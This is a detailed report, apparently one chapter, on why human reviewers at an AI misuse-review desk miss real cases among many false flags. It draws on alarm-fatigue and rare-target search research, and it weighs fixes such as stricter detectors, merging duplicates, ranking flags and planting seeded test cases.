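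In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. In the second half of that experiment, participants whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. The second experiment let participants check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Participants checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false, and nobody in that group ignored 90% or more. When most alarms were false, participants also completed fewer orders in their other task than those in the first experiment had.

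Making each check take about 14 seconds had little effect. Giving participants another task at the same time had more effect, and three of the 12 people for whom 10% of alarms were true then ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

A review desk is more like the experiments with checking, because reviewers can open the conversation and read it. That is encouraging for a desk with enough time. But reading takes longer than eight seconds and does not always show whether a flag is correct, whereas a check in the experiments always did. The lowest share of true alarms that Manzey and colleagues tried, 10%, was also eleven times the share on the example desk. If reviewers who have to open every flag show a cry-wolf effect, they will probably read less carefully, while the log would still record a decision on every flag.

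False alarms may also change how people behave when the detector is silent. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well without one. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses, where the detector fails to sound an alarm, should reduce reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect of false alarms on reliance.

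Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, cite evidence that people use an aid less if it is prone to false alarms than if it is prone to misses. One explanation is that people side with an aid whose bias matches their own. They tested this in a simulated baggage search, a task closer to a reviewer's, and found no such tendency. For a review desk, reliance on the aid matters mostly within a conversation, where a few false alarms might even help by making the reviewer read beyond the highlighted messages.

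### A field where the effect did not appear

Studies of professionals at work are useful because laboratory alarms carry no real danger. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined aircraft tracks around 495 alerts that warned US controllers of a possible collision. About 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that these included true alerts or that controllers responded more slowly. In many cases, controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports the same pattern in 497 alerts at five facilities.

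These controllers had two advantages over a misuse reviewer. More than half of their alerts were true, and they were already watching the aircraft, so the alerts backed up their own judgement. A reviewer usually knows nothing about a conversation until the detector flags it. Some controllers face a false alarm rate like the example desk's. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a system covering West African airspace over 11 months and judged 313 false.

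The estimated share of false alerts can depend on how researchers decide which alerts are false. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at US en-route centres were nuisances, based on how long alerts lasted, how often controllers responded and when. Wickens and colleagues used aircraft tracks and got a lower figure. An estimate that counts unanswered alerts as likely nuisances can't identify real alerts that controllers ignored. A review desk makes the same mistake if it measures its detector's precision by the share of flags that reviewers escalate, because any real misuse the reviewers miss is then counted as a false alarm.

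### Alert fatigue in clinics and security centres

Doctors who prescribe electronically override most of the drug-interaction warnings and care reminders they receive. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations. Clinicians may be overloaded, with more information than they have time to sort, or desensitized, responding less to an alert because they have seen it before. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, with about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

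The results fitted overload better than desensitization. For every extra reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats (reminders the clinician had already received about the same patient that year) was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders over time. Only one, about flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because of the season.

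Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts that prompted doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study was observational, and nobody judged whether each override was right. A doctor may be right to ignore the fifth copy of a reminder. The study therefore shows what makes clinicians accept fewer alerts without establishing what makes them miss important ones.

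More recent hospital research supports this but is not conclusive. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4, and staff in some hospitals had deliberately disabled alarms. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so unhelpful that staff did not rely on them. A manager who only asks reviewers whether they feel tired could therefore miss that they have stopped relying on the alerts.

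Security operations centres, where analysts check alarms about possible attacks on computer networks, are probably the closest comparison to a misuse desk. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. A lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99%.

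The interviews showed that this figure combines two kinds of alarm. Sometimes the tool is wrong. More often, according to the analysts, it correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but there is a legitimate explanation, which they call a benign trigger. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not switch the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

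A misuse detector can raise two kinds of false alarm. It may flag a cookery question because of an unlucky phrase, or it may correctly detect a request for malware that comes from someone whose job is to test their own company's defences. Better training of the detector will mainly reduce the first kind. The security tester's conversation has the same content as misuse, so the reviewer needs information about the account, and has to consider that an attacker can also claim to be a tester.

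Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own centre. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a true problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely justify their answers correctly. The percentage is uncertain because so few people took part, and a reviewer on the example desk could beat it by dismissing every flag unread. Asking reviewers to give reasons for a sample of their dismissals would reveal whether someone was doing this.

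### Separating discounting, distrust and overload

If reviewers discount flags rationally, the size of the effect should be predictable. When the detector's false alarms double, (1 − p)/p doubles, and the best criterion rises by ln 2 / 2.5, or about 0.28. If missing real misuse is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer's catch rate should then fall from 98.3% to 96.8%. If it falls to 80%, rational discounting does not fully explain the drop.

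Improving the detector can help a manager tell whether reviewers were only discounting its flags or had lost trust in it. Reviewers who were only discounting should lower their criterion again once they have been told about the improvement and had time to see it. Those who have lost trust will keep dismissing too many flags. They may also start to dismiss flags from a different detector whose precision has not changed, which discounting would not explain.

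Overload rises and falls with the length of the queue, so the best test is to compare busy and quiet weeks in which the same share of flags was real. Overloaded reviewers will read less, so their sensitivity should fall along with their catch rate. Their sensitivity should recover when the queue shortens. A distrustful reviewer may also read less, but will do so on quiet days too. To check for overload from repeated flags on one account, the manager can compare decisions on the account's fourth flag with decisions on similar first flags from other accounts.

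Several things often change at once. A new version of a detector may send more flags, with a smaller share of them real, in the same week that a colleague leaves. If the manager can control the queue, it is better to shorten it for a random half of the reviewers while keeping the same mix of flags. If their catch rate rises, volume was part of the problem. The comparison needs flags with known answers.

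### Why appeals do not measure false alarms

AI companies publish the number of bans that users successfully appeal, which looks like a measure of wrong decisions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. For the previous six months, Anthropic listed 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
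|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold. A larger share of the bans may have been wrong, but Anthropic may also have become more lenient on appeal or started banning a different mix of accounts.

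None of these percentages is a false-alarm rate for human review. Only banned users can appeal, so the figures leave out the harmless flags that a reviewer dismissed. Anthropic does not say how many bans a person decided and how many were automatic. It also bans accounts for reasons other than misuse, such as using Claude from an unsupported region. Some of the appeals it decided in one half-year may concern bans from the half-year before.

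The figures don't show how many bans were wrong, either. There were 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026 if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, or about 1.2 million if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned. Both assumptions are probably false, because a user with a free account may just open another one instead of appealing, and a user with a good case has more reason to appeal. The figures also don't include misuse that went undetected.

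A company could get a proper rate by drawing a random sample of reviewers' decisions, including dismissals, and having someone else judge each case again without seeing the first decision.

### A more precise detector

The most direct remedy for false alarms is to produce fewer of them, by building a better detector or making the current one stricter. These two changes have very different effects on real cases of misuse.

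If we model the detector's scores with the same two bell curves as a reviewer's impressions, its d′ is 1.28 + 2.33, or 3.61, because it catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. Raising its threshold until it wrongly flags only 0.1% would lower its catch rate to Φ(3.61 − 3.09), or about 70%.

| Detector | Real cases flagged, of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
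|---|---|---|---|
| Present detector | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| Present detector with a stricter threshold | 70 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |
| Better detector | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

Both changes cut the queue by almost nine-tenths, but the stricter threshold also removes 20 real cases that no reviewer will see. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the reviewers behave. The cautious reviewer with c = 1 catches about 60% of real cases, or 54 of 90. That reviewer would have to catch 77% of the remaining 70 to find as many.

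Such a rise is possible because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are less rare. With the stricter detector, a reviewer who wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible would go from catching 24 of 90 real cases to 40 of 70. But a reviewer who used the best criterion for a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would go from 88 or 89 catches to 70. A stricter threshold can therefore help when reviewers dismiss too many flags, but it loses real cases that a lower criterion would keep. These calculations assume that d′ stays at 2.5, which is optimistic because the harmless flags that pass a stricter threshold are the ones that look most like misuse.

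The 20 lost cases would be the ones with the lowest scores, probably including coded language, plans spread over many messages, and kinds of misuse that were rare in the detector's training data. A company could limit the damage by keeping a low threshold for the most dangerous categories and raising it for minor ones.

Security analysts spend much of their time on less drastic changes. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, they learn what normal activity looks like in each organisation, adjust the rules to fit, and review past alarms with the customer to see which were useful. A misuse desk could likewise list the most common harmless patterns and ask engineers to deal with those first. A second person needs to check the examples before engineers train the detector on them. If the desk labels every dismissed flag as harmless, the detector will learn to ignore any misuse the reviewers missed.

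Removing irrelevant alerts seems to help, though perhaps not by much. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before staff removed the irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards.

### Merging duplicates

Ancker and colleagues found that about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts were repeats about the same patient. Suppose that 30% of the flags on the example desk are also repeats about an account already in the queue. Combining each account's flags into one item would reduce the queue from 10,089 items to about 7,060. The queue would still contain every real case of misuse, provided that each combined item includes all of the account's flagged messages.

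Merging repeat flags from the same account does less to raise the prevalence of real misuse. If accounts with real misuse and harmless accounts produce repeats at the same rate, the prevalence stays at 1 in 112. If all the repeats come from harmless users, such as a novelist who writes about murder every evening, it rises to about 1 in 78.

Repeated flags can also be evidence. Five in a week may mean that a user's plans are developing, so the reviewer should see how many flags there were and when. Flags that arrive after a dismissal need particular care. A clinician who had overridden the first copy of a reminder had an 88% chance of overriding a later copy, compared with 52% for one who had accepted the first. The first decision was probably often correct, but a reviewer who has wrongly dismissed an account might repeat the mistake. A desk could reopen the case, put the new messages at the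 top and assign it to a different reviewer.

### Ranking by likelihood and severity

When reviewers cannot read every flag promptly, they can rank flags by multiplying the probability that each one is real by the harm of missing it. If the harm of missing an attack plan is rated 1,000 and that of missing a spammer is rated 5, a flag with a 2% chance of being an attack plan scores 20, and one with a 60% chance of being spam scores 3. Reviewers would read the possible attack plan first, even though it is probably harmless.

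Splitting the queue at the stricter threshold, without discarding the flags below it, shows the effect of likelihood alone. The upper part has about 1,070 flags and 70 of the 90 real cases, so reviewers who start there will see 78% of the real cases in the first 11% of the queue. The other 20 are among some 9,000 flags in the lower part, or about 1 in 450.

If reviewers read the whole queue on time, ranking loses nothing and they reach most of the dangerous cases sooner. If they never reach the bottom, ranking has the same effect as making the detector stricter, without anyone having decided to do so. The desk should therefore record how many flags expire unread. The lower part is also harder to review well, because real cases are a quarter as common there as in the original queue. Mixing some of those flags into the upper part would prevent any reviewer from spending a whole shift on them.

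### Showing the detector's confidence

A likelihood alarm indicates how probable it is that something is wrong, whereas an ordinary alarm is only on or off. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that likelihood alarms considerably improve decisions when people have no other information. Reviewers do have other information, so they may gain less.

On the example desk, flags in the upper part of the queue could be labeled "about 1 in 15 flags like this are real", and those in the lower part "about 1 in 450". Reviewers could then be suitably skeptical of the weaker flags without losing trust in the stronger ones. The figures must come from past flags that have been checked. A detector's raw score of 0.87 does not mean that 87% of such flags are real, and reviewers who read it that way will feel deceived after a few days.

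A low figure could also encourage reviewers to dismiss a flag unread, especially when they are busy. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment with extra work, the group whose alarms were true only 10% of the time ignored the most alarms. If missing a real case is 1,000 times as bad as reading a false alarm, a flag with a 1 in 450 chance of being real still deserves a full reading. The label should include this explanation, or the desk could reveal the figure only after the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

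Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues also complained about alarms that came without an explanation. A reviewer can see what to check from a label such as "asks how to make a named poison, after six messages about a relative", but not from a number.

There is little evidence on how these changes perform across organisations. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that ranking alerts in tiers and suppressing some with machine learning have both proved feasible in hospitals, but in single-site studies. A misuse desk would do well to introduce one change at a time and measure the catch rate before and after each.

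## Deciding whether to seed, from controlled experiments

A seeded test alert gives the manager of a review desk a flag with a known answer, and that alone may justify planting some. Managers also hope that seeds will keep reviewers alert enough to catch more real cases. To test this, an experiment has to compare how many real targets people find with and without planted targets in the queue. Counting only the planted targets is not enough, because people might simply get better at spotting those.

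Researchers have run such experiments since the 1960s, with tones, sonar displays, lines on a screen and simulated X-rays. In most of them, people caught more real targets while researchers kept planting test targets. The benefit was usually larger when people got feedback on the planted targets and when those targets resembled the real ones. When targets were hard to tell from harmless items, people usually also made more false reports, which are like a reviewer's false escalations. None of these experiments used written conversations, and most made targets far more common than a working review team could.

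### Signals with and without feedback

Wilkinson (1964), in *Artificial "signals" as an aid to an inspection task*, asked people to listen to tone pulses for an hour and report the few that differed in length from the rest. Each hour contained eight of these real signals. Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals to some sessions, and varied how closely they resembled the real ones and how much feedback the listeners got.

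| Artificial signals | Feedback | Real signals detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | Full | 90% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | Reduced | 72% |
| 40, unlike the real ones | Full | 62% |
| 40, identical to the real ones | None | 47% |

The 40 extra signals raised detection by seven percentage points (about half a signal per session) without feedback and by 50 points with full feedback.

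Reece's 1973 master's thesis, *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, reviews the early research and describes Wilkinson's design in more detail. Listeners had to distinguish 0.5-second pulses from 0.37-second pulses against white noise, and the artificial signals that differed from the real ones lasted 0.66 seconds. According to Reece, listeners made more false reports in the sessions with artificial signals, so part of the gain came from listeners being more willing to report a signal. The thesis also states that the differing signals helped more than identical ones, but Wilkinson's own figures show the opposite.

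Sonar operators work under conditions closer to a reviewer's. Their targets are rare and faint, and they usually don't find out whether a report was right or they missed something. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) describes four experiments that added artificial targets to a sonar task and gave people feedback on their performance. This made detection markedly faster in all four, and the advantage generally grew the longer people had been on watch. A fifth experiment, with trained operators and prototype displays for an advanced sonar system, confirmed the benefit.

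People in the sonar experiments lowered their threshold for reporting a target, but they also got better at detecting targets and spent more time looking at the display. False reports rose modestly. Mackie and colleagues considered the increase tolerable because people found targets much sooner and quickly recognised most of their own false reports. They also concluded that the higher signal rate alone could not explain the improvement. Their main measure was speed, but in misuse review, it matters more whether a reviewer catches a case at all. A slow sonar operator may still notice a target while it remains on the display, but a reviewer who dismisses a flag rarely sees it again.

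### Artificial signals that need no report

Most review teams would expect a reviewer to escalate a seed. Reece tested whether artificial signals could also help if people had to recognise them and leave them alone. Thirty students, in three groups of ten, watched lines appear on a screen for an hour. Ordinary lines were 3 cm long. Signals made up about 1.2% of all lines and were 1 mm longer, or 2 mm longer for the few people who could not see a 1 mm difference.

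The first group saw four signals in each quarter of an hour, and its detection rate fell significantly between the first quarter and the last. The second group saw more real signals as the hour went on. The third group saw the same number of real signals as the first, plus eight artificial lines in the second half-hour, which were 2 mm longer than a signal and which participants were not supposed to report. Detection did not fall significantly in the second or third group. Sensitivity stayed roughly constant in all three groups, so the difference seems to come from the criterion, which rose through the hour only in the first group.

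Reece used one artificial signal for every two real ones, a ratio low enough for a working desk. The evidence is thin, though. Participants in the first and third groups saw only four real signals in each quarter of an hour. Reece also compared the first and last quarters within each group but did not test whether the groups differed from each other, so the artificial signals may only have reduced the decline to a size the experiment was too small to detect. In a third experiment, people who could easily tell the lines apart showed no significant decline, so reviewers who find their task easy may have no decline for seeds to remove.

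Earlier results differ on how much planting is useful. According to Reece, Bakan (1959) found that people listening for particular runs of three digits detected more of them when they also had to listen for the digit 6, which came ten times as often. Budin (1965) found that a few dummy signals helped keep performance steady, but many made the decline worse.

Baker and O'Hanlon (1968) found no overall benefit from artificial signals. Participants watched for changes in brightness for 90 minutes, and some also occasionally saw a second, identical display. In two groups, people were more likely to detect the first real signal after the second display came on, but average detection did not differ significantly between any groups. In both of those groups, two real signals always followed soon after the second display came on, so participants may have learned to treat it as a warning. Reviewers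 could learn a similar pattern if seeds always arrived at the start of a shift. Reece suggests that a copy of the whole display was an odd kind of artificial signal and that half an hour between appearances was too long.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

Most attempts to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets have failed. Researchers have used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, filmed them at work, and split each picture into two halves, but none of these reduced the effect. Taylor and colleagues (2022) eliminated it by asking people to pick out, in every picture, the item that most resembled the target. For a reviewer, that would be like escalating something from every conversation. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the misses returned.

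In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped, which was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe the burst experiment. Participants first practised on 300 simulated luggage X-rays, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of these contained a weapon. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this search. Half of the burst images contained a weapon, and participants received feedback on every answer. Participants missed no larger a share of the rare weapons than of the common ones, but they made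 more false reports. Their sensitivity stayed about the same, and they had kept the criterion that suited the bursts.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested a burst with 125 newly trained screeners over five blocks. In the low-prevalence block after the burst, the screeners detected more targets and their criterion was lower, though the extra practice they had by then could account for some of the improvement. According to Chen and Howe, sensitivity also rose, both in this experiment and in a similar one with specialists who screen cell samples for cervical cancer. Both groups had trained for the work, which makes them the most relevant participants for a review desk.

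A burst would be awkward to run on a review desk. Forty conversations take much longer to read than 40 X-rays, and reviewers would be away from the real queue the whole time. They would also soon notice that half the flags in the burst were serious.

### Probes scattered through the search

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the planted targets out instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays of L shapes for a T, which appeared in 25 of them. Each student also did a version with 50 extra displays. For some students, the extra displays came in a single burst in the middle, and half contained a T. For the others, all 50 contained a T and appeared at random points throughout the search. After each extra display, the student saw the correct answer for three seconds. The scattered displays, which the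 researchers call probes, correspond closely to seeds with immediate feedback.

Both arrangements helped students find more of the 25 real targets, by about the same amount. False reports stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to decide that a display was empty, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76, which would fit a more thorough search.

Because scattered seeds and a burst gave equal benefit, a review desk can use scattered seeds, which interrupt the work less and let a manager follow a reviewer's catch rate over time. The comparison may slightly favor scattering, however, because the scattered arrangement had 50 planted targets and the burst had only 25.

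The later experiments used two targets, a T and an O, among L and Q shapes. Each target appeared in 15 of 150 real displays, and the researchers again added 50 probes. The hit rates for real targets in the third and fourth experiments were as follows.

| Experiment | Targets counted | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, with eye tracking | Both | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Fourth, with and without feedback | Both | 68.7% | 74.4% |
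| Fourth | The one in 80% of probes | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Fourth | The one in 20% of probes | 66.9% | 69.9% |

These gains are real but modest. With probes, the students in these two experiments still missed about a quarter of the targets.

### How closely a seed has to match the real case

In the second experiment, with 160 students, Becker and colleagues varied how many of the probes contained each target. The more often a target appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it in the real displays. The average gain, in standard deviations of the students' individual gains, was 0.82 for a target that appeared in every probe, 0.60 for one in 80% of probes and 0.25 for one in 20%. Students who saw only one of the two targets in the probes got no better at finding the other. They found it slightly less often than without probes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

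The eye-tracking experiment suggests why. Becker's group followed the gaze of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 items. In displays without a target, the students looked first at shapes that resembled the most common probe target, such as Qs if most probes had contained an O. This preference lasted for about the first 12 places they looked. With probes, the students never looked at the target in 12.5% of the displays that contained one, compared with 17.8% without probes. They did not inspect more items before giving up, and they were no less likely to overlook a target they had looked at directly.

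Reviewers might similarly start scanning for whatever the seeds usually contain. If most seeds involve requests for malware, reviewers may get quicker at spotting code but no better at recognising a user who is grooming a child. However, categories of misuse have more in common than an O and a T, which share no features. For example, someone planning a poisoning and someone planning a shooting may both ask how to avoid suspicion.

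Other experiments suggest that a seed need not match exactly. In the burst experiment by Wolfe's group, the bursts used different guns and knives from the rest of the search. Chen and Howe describe another part of the 2007 study, in which people found a rare tool more often when a different tool was common. A water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Wilkinson's unlike signals did help, raising detection from 40% to 62%, but a pulse that is too long still makes the listener pay attention to length. A desk would probably do best to treat each category of misuse separately and expect little benefit for any that its seeds leave out.

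### Whether feedback is essential

In their fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues gave about half of 81 students feedback on the probes. The others got no feedback and could not tell the probes from real displays. They still got better at finding the target that appeared in 80% of the probes, by 0.54 standard deviations, about as much as the group with feedback. Becker and colleagues concluded that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. That contradicts Wilkinson's finding that listeners gained almost nothing from artificial signals without feedback. It also fits poorly with the sonar experiments, in which the higher signal rate was only part of the explanation.

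One possible reason, though it doesn't explain Wilkinson's result, is that people who miss a planted target don't know it was there, so it can't make targets seem more common. Wilkinson's artificial signals sounded exactly like the real ones, so listeners who caught 47% would have noticed about 23 of the 48 in an hour, compared with about three of eight without artificial signals. Signals must have seemed about seven times as common, yet detection hardly improved.

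Differences between the tasks may explain more. Someone who spots a T among Ls knows it is a T without being told. Someone who thinks a pulse sounded a fraction of a second too short can't be sure, and will learn very little from 40 more uncertain decisions unless somebody says which were right. The students could also use what they learned from the probes to choose where to look next, whereas a listener hears one pulse at a time and has no such choice. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of task directly.

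Feedback may also change how willing people are to report a target. According to *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), people seem to aim for roughly equal numbers of misses and false reports, so they miss a large share of targets when targets are rare. Participants detected more targets when researchers told them they had missed more than they really had. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports fewer misses with false feedback, and with greater motivation. Truthful feedback on a missed seed might have a similar effect on reviewers who assume they rarely miss anything.

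Becker's group recommends feedback even though it was not essential in their experiment. Students who got feedback found 75.1% of targets overall, compared with 68.0% for the others. But these averages include the block without probes, where nobody got feedback, and the advantage was not reliably larger in the block with probes. Some of the difference may just mean that the feedback group had better searchers. Feedback also seemed to help students find the target that appeared in only 20% of probes, but that result is significant only on a one-sided test.

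Judging a flagged conversation is more like judging the length of a tone than finding a T, because a reviewer who escalates a seed about an ambiguous threat can't know the decision was right without being told. Wilkinson's result is therefore the safer guide, and a review team that never reveals the answers to its seeds can't count on them to help reviewers catch more real cases.

### Better judgement or more escalation

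People in the sonar experiments lowered their reporting threshold, and so did the airport screeners after a burst. The students in Becker's eye-tracking experiment apparently did not. A lower threshold should have led them to miss fewer of the targets they looked at, but probes did not have that effect.

Once someone has looked directly at a T, however, their threshold for reporting a target makes little difference. The students so rarely reported a target that was not there that Becker and colleagues say they could not calculate sensitivity or criterion in the usual way, so their finding of no change in criterion is indirect. By contrast, a sonar operator has to decide how much evidence is enough, because a faint trace could be a submarine or noise.

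Chen and Howe wanted to know whether planted tumours could replace the Australian practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. Their two experiments differed mainly in how easily participants could recognise the target. In one arrangement, two people searched each image and a third settled any disagreement. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The searchers knew that targets had been planted and why, and got feedback only on those. Other participants then checked the searchers' decisions.

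When the target was a faint letter T, planting probably raised detection compared with double reading (the odds were about 9 to 1) and may have raised false reports as well. The odds that sensitivity was higher were only about 3 to 1. When the target was a fuzzy disc that looked more like a tumour, detection again rose, but false reports almost tripled to around 20%, and there was no sign of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic.

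The experiments' comparison was demanding because double reading already gives each target two chances of being found. They therefore provide little evidence about whether seeding would help a desk where one person reads each flag. They do suggest that seeding would lead to more false escalations as well as more catches at a desk with ambiguous flags. They also show that people can change their criterion even when they know in advance that many of the targets are artificial.

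A lower criterion may still be what a desk needs if its reviewers are like the cautious one in the earlier example. The manager could also ask for more escalations, which needs no setup. Early experiments reviewed by Reece give conflicting evidence on whether this works. Levine (1966) found that people's criteria depended on the penalties for errors. Williges (1971) changed both the payoffs and the frequency of signals, and only the frequency had a significant effect. Guralnick (1972) gave one group ten times as many points for a detection as for a correct rejection, and its members did almost exactly as well as people who got one point for each. The points counted only towards a $25 prize for the highest scorer, so they may have been a weak incentive. A desk could try new instructions first and plant seeds if reviewers still dismiss too many flags.

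### How long the benefit lasts

None of these experiments shows a benefit that lasts long after the planting stops. Wilkinson's listeners did two hour-long sessions with artificial signals, on separate days. Becker's students searched the same block of displays that contained the probes. The trained screeners still did better in the block after their burst, but that was the last of the five blocks.

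Chen and Howe planted targets throughout the search because, they say, the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. In the sonar experiments, the advantage tended to grow over a watch, but the task included artificial targets and feedback throughout.

Training may have a somewhat longer effect. Reece describes experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley in which people practised with signals that were either fairly common (18%) or rare (2%). Those who practised with common signals detected more in the main session. But detection fell most steeply over the session when the signal rate differed from the practice rate. Reviewers whose training was full of dramatic examples may therefore start well and then get worse as they learn what the real queue is like.

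It is unclear whether a seed's effect fades with time or with the number of harmless items that follow it. A few dozen X-rays take minutes to search, while a few dozen conversations could take a reviewer most of a day. One seed might therefore help for several hours if the effect depends on the number of items, but if it depends on time, the effect could be gone before the reviewer finishes the next long conversation.

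### What the laboratory rates would mean for a desk

The experiments changed how common targets were in very different ways. The next table shows how many targets researchers planted for each real one, and what share of all items contained a target before and after planting. The last row gives the same figures for the example desk, which has 90 real cases among 10,089 flags, if the manager adds 101 seeds, about one per 100 flags.

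| Experiment | Planted targets per real one | Items with a target, before planting | Items with a target, after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reece, lines | 0.5 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Becker and colleagues, scattered probes, one target | 2 | 10% | 25% |
| Becker and colleagues, two targets | 1.7 | 20% | 40% |
| Wolfe's group (2007), bursts | 10 | 2% | 16% |
| Chen and Howe, simulated tumours | 18 | 4% | 44% |
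| Example desk with 101 seeds | 1.1 | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Wilkinson planted five signals for each real one. On the example desk, that ratio would require 450 seeds, the burst experiment's ratio 900, and Chen and Howe's about 1,600. Someone has to write or find each seeded conversation and make it convincing.

The desk would need only 180 seeds to match the ratio of seeds to real cases in Becker's first experiment. But if seeds work by making targets seem common, the share of items that contain a target matters more than that ratio, and 180 seeds would raise the share only to 2.6%. To reach the 25% in Becker's experiment, the desk would need about 3,240 seeds, or 36 for every real case. Reviewers would have a third more to read. If each seed took an hour to prepare, preparing them all would take one person nearly two years.

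The formula for the best criterion gives a rough idea of what a more realistic number could do. Suppose that reviewers can't tell seeds from real cases and adjust their criterion to the share of flags that seem real. With 101 seeds, there are 9,999 harmless flags and 191 that look like misuse, so the odds against a flag being one of these fall from 111 to 52. With d′ = 2.5, the criterion then falls by

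ln(111/52) / 2.5 ≈ 0.30

The cautious reviewer's criterion would fall from 1 to 0.70. That reviewer would catch about 64 of the 90 real cases (71%) instead of 54 (60%), but false escalations would rise from about 122 to 256. Catching ten more real cases is worth 134 more false escalations if a miss is at least 14 times as bad as a false escalation, before counting the work of making and reading the seeds.

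The calculation probably overstates how much reviewers would adjust. Wilkinson's listeners adjusted much less when signals became more common without feedback, and reviewers who learn to recognise seeds would have no reason to adjust at all. However, the calculation may understate the effect of feedback, which could improve sensitivity as well as lower the criterion, as it may have done in the sonar experiments. Of the studies in the table, only Reece's had rates like those of the example desk, and it had ten people in each group.

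A manager who plants about one seed per 100 flags and reveals the answers can reasonably hope for a small rise in the catch rate for the kinds of misuse the seeds resemble. That benefit is too uncertain to justify much expense by itself, so the main reason to seed at that rate is to learn from the reviewers' answers. A manager who wants seeds mainly to keep reviewers alert should first test whether they help reviewers catch real cases.

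Such a test would be slow. If half the reviewers worked with seeds and half without, and seeds raised the catch rate from 60% to 71%, each half would have to see about 290 real cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The example desk receives 90 real cases per million conversations, so the test would need the flags from more than six million conversations. A second team would also have to recheck the dismissed flags to find the real cases each half missed.

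## What routine use of planted tests has shown

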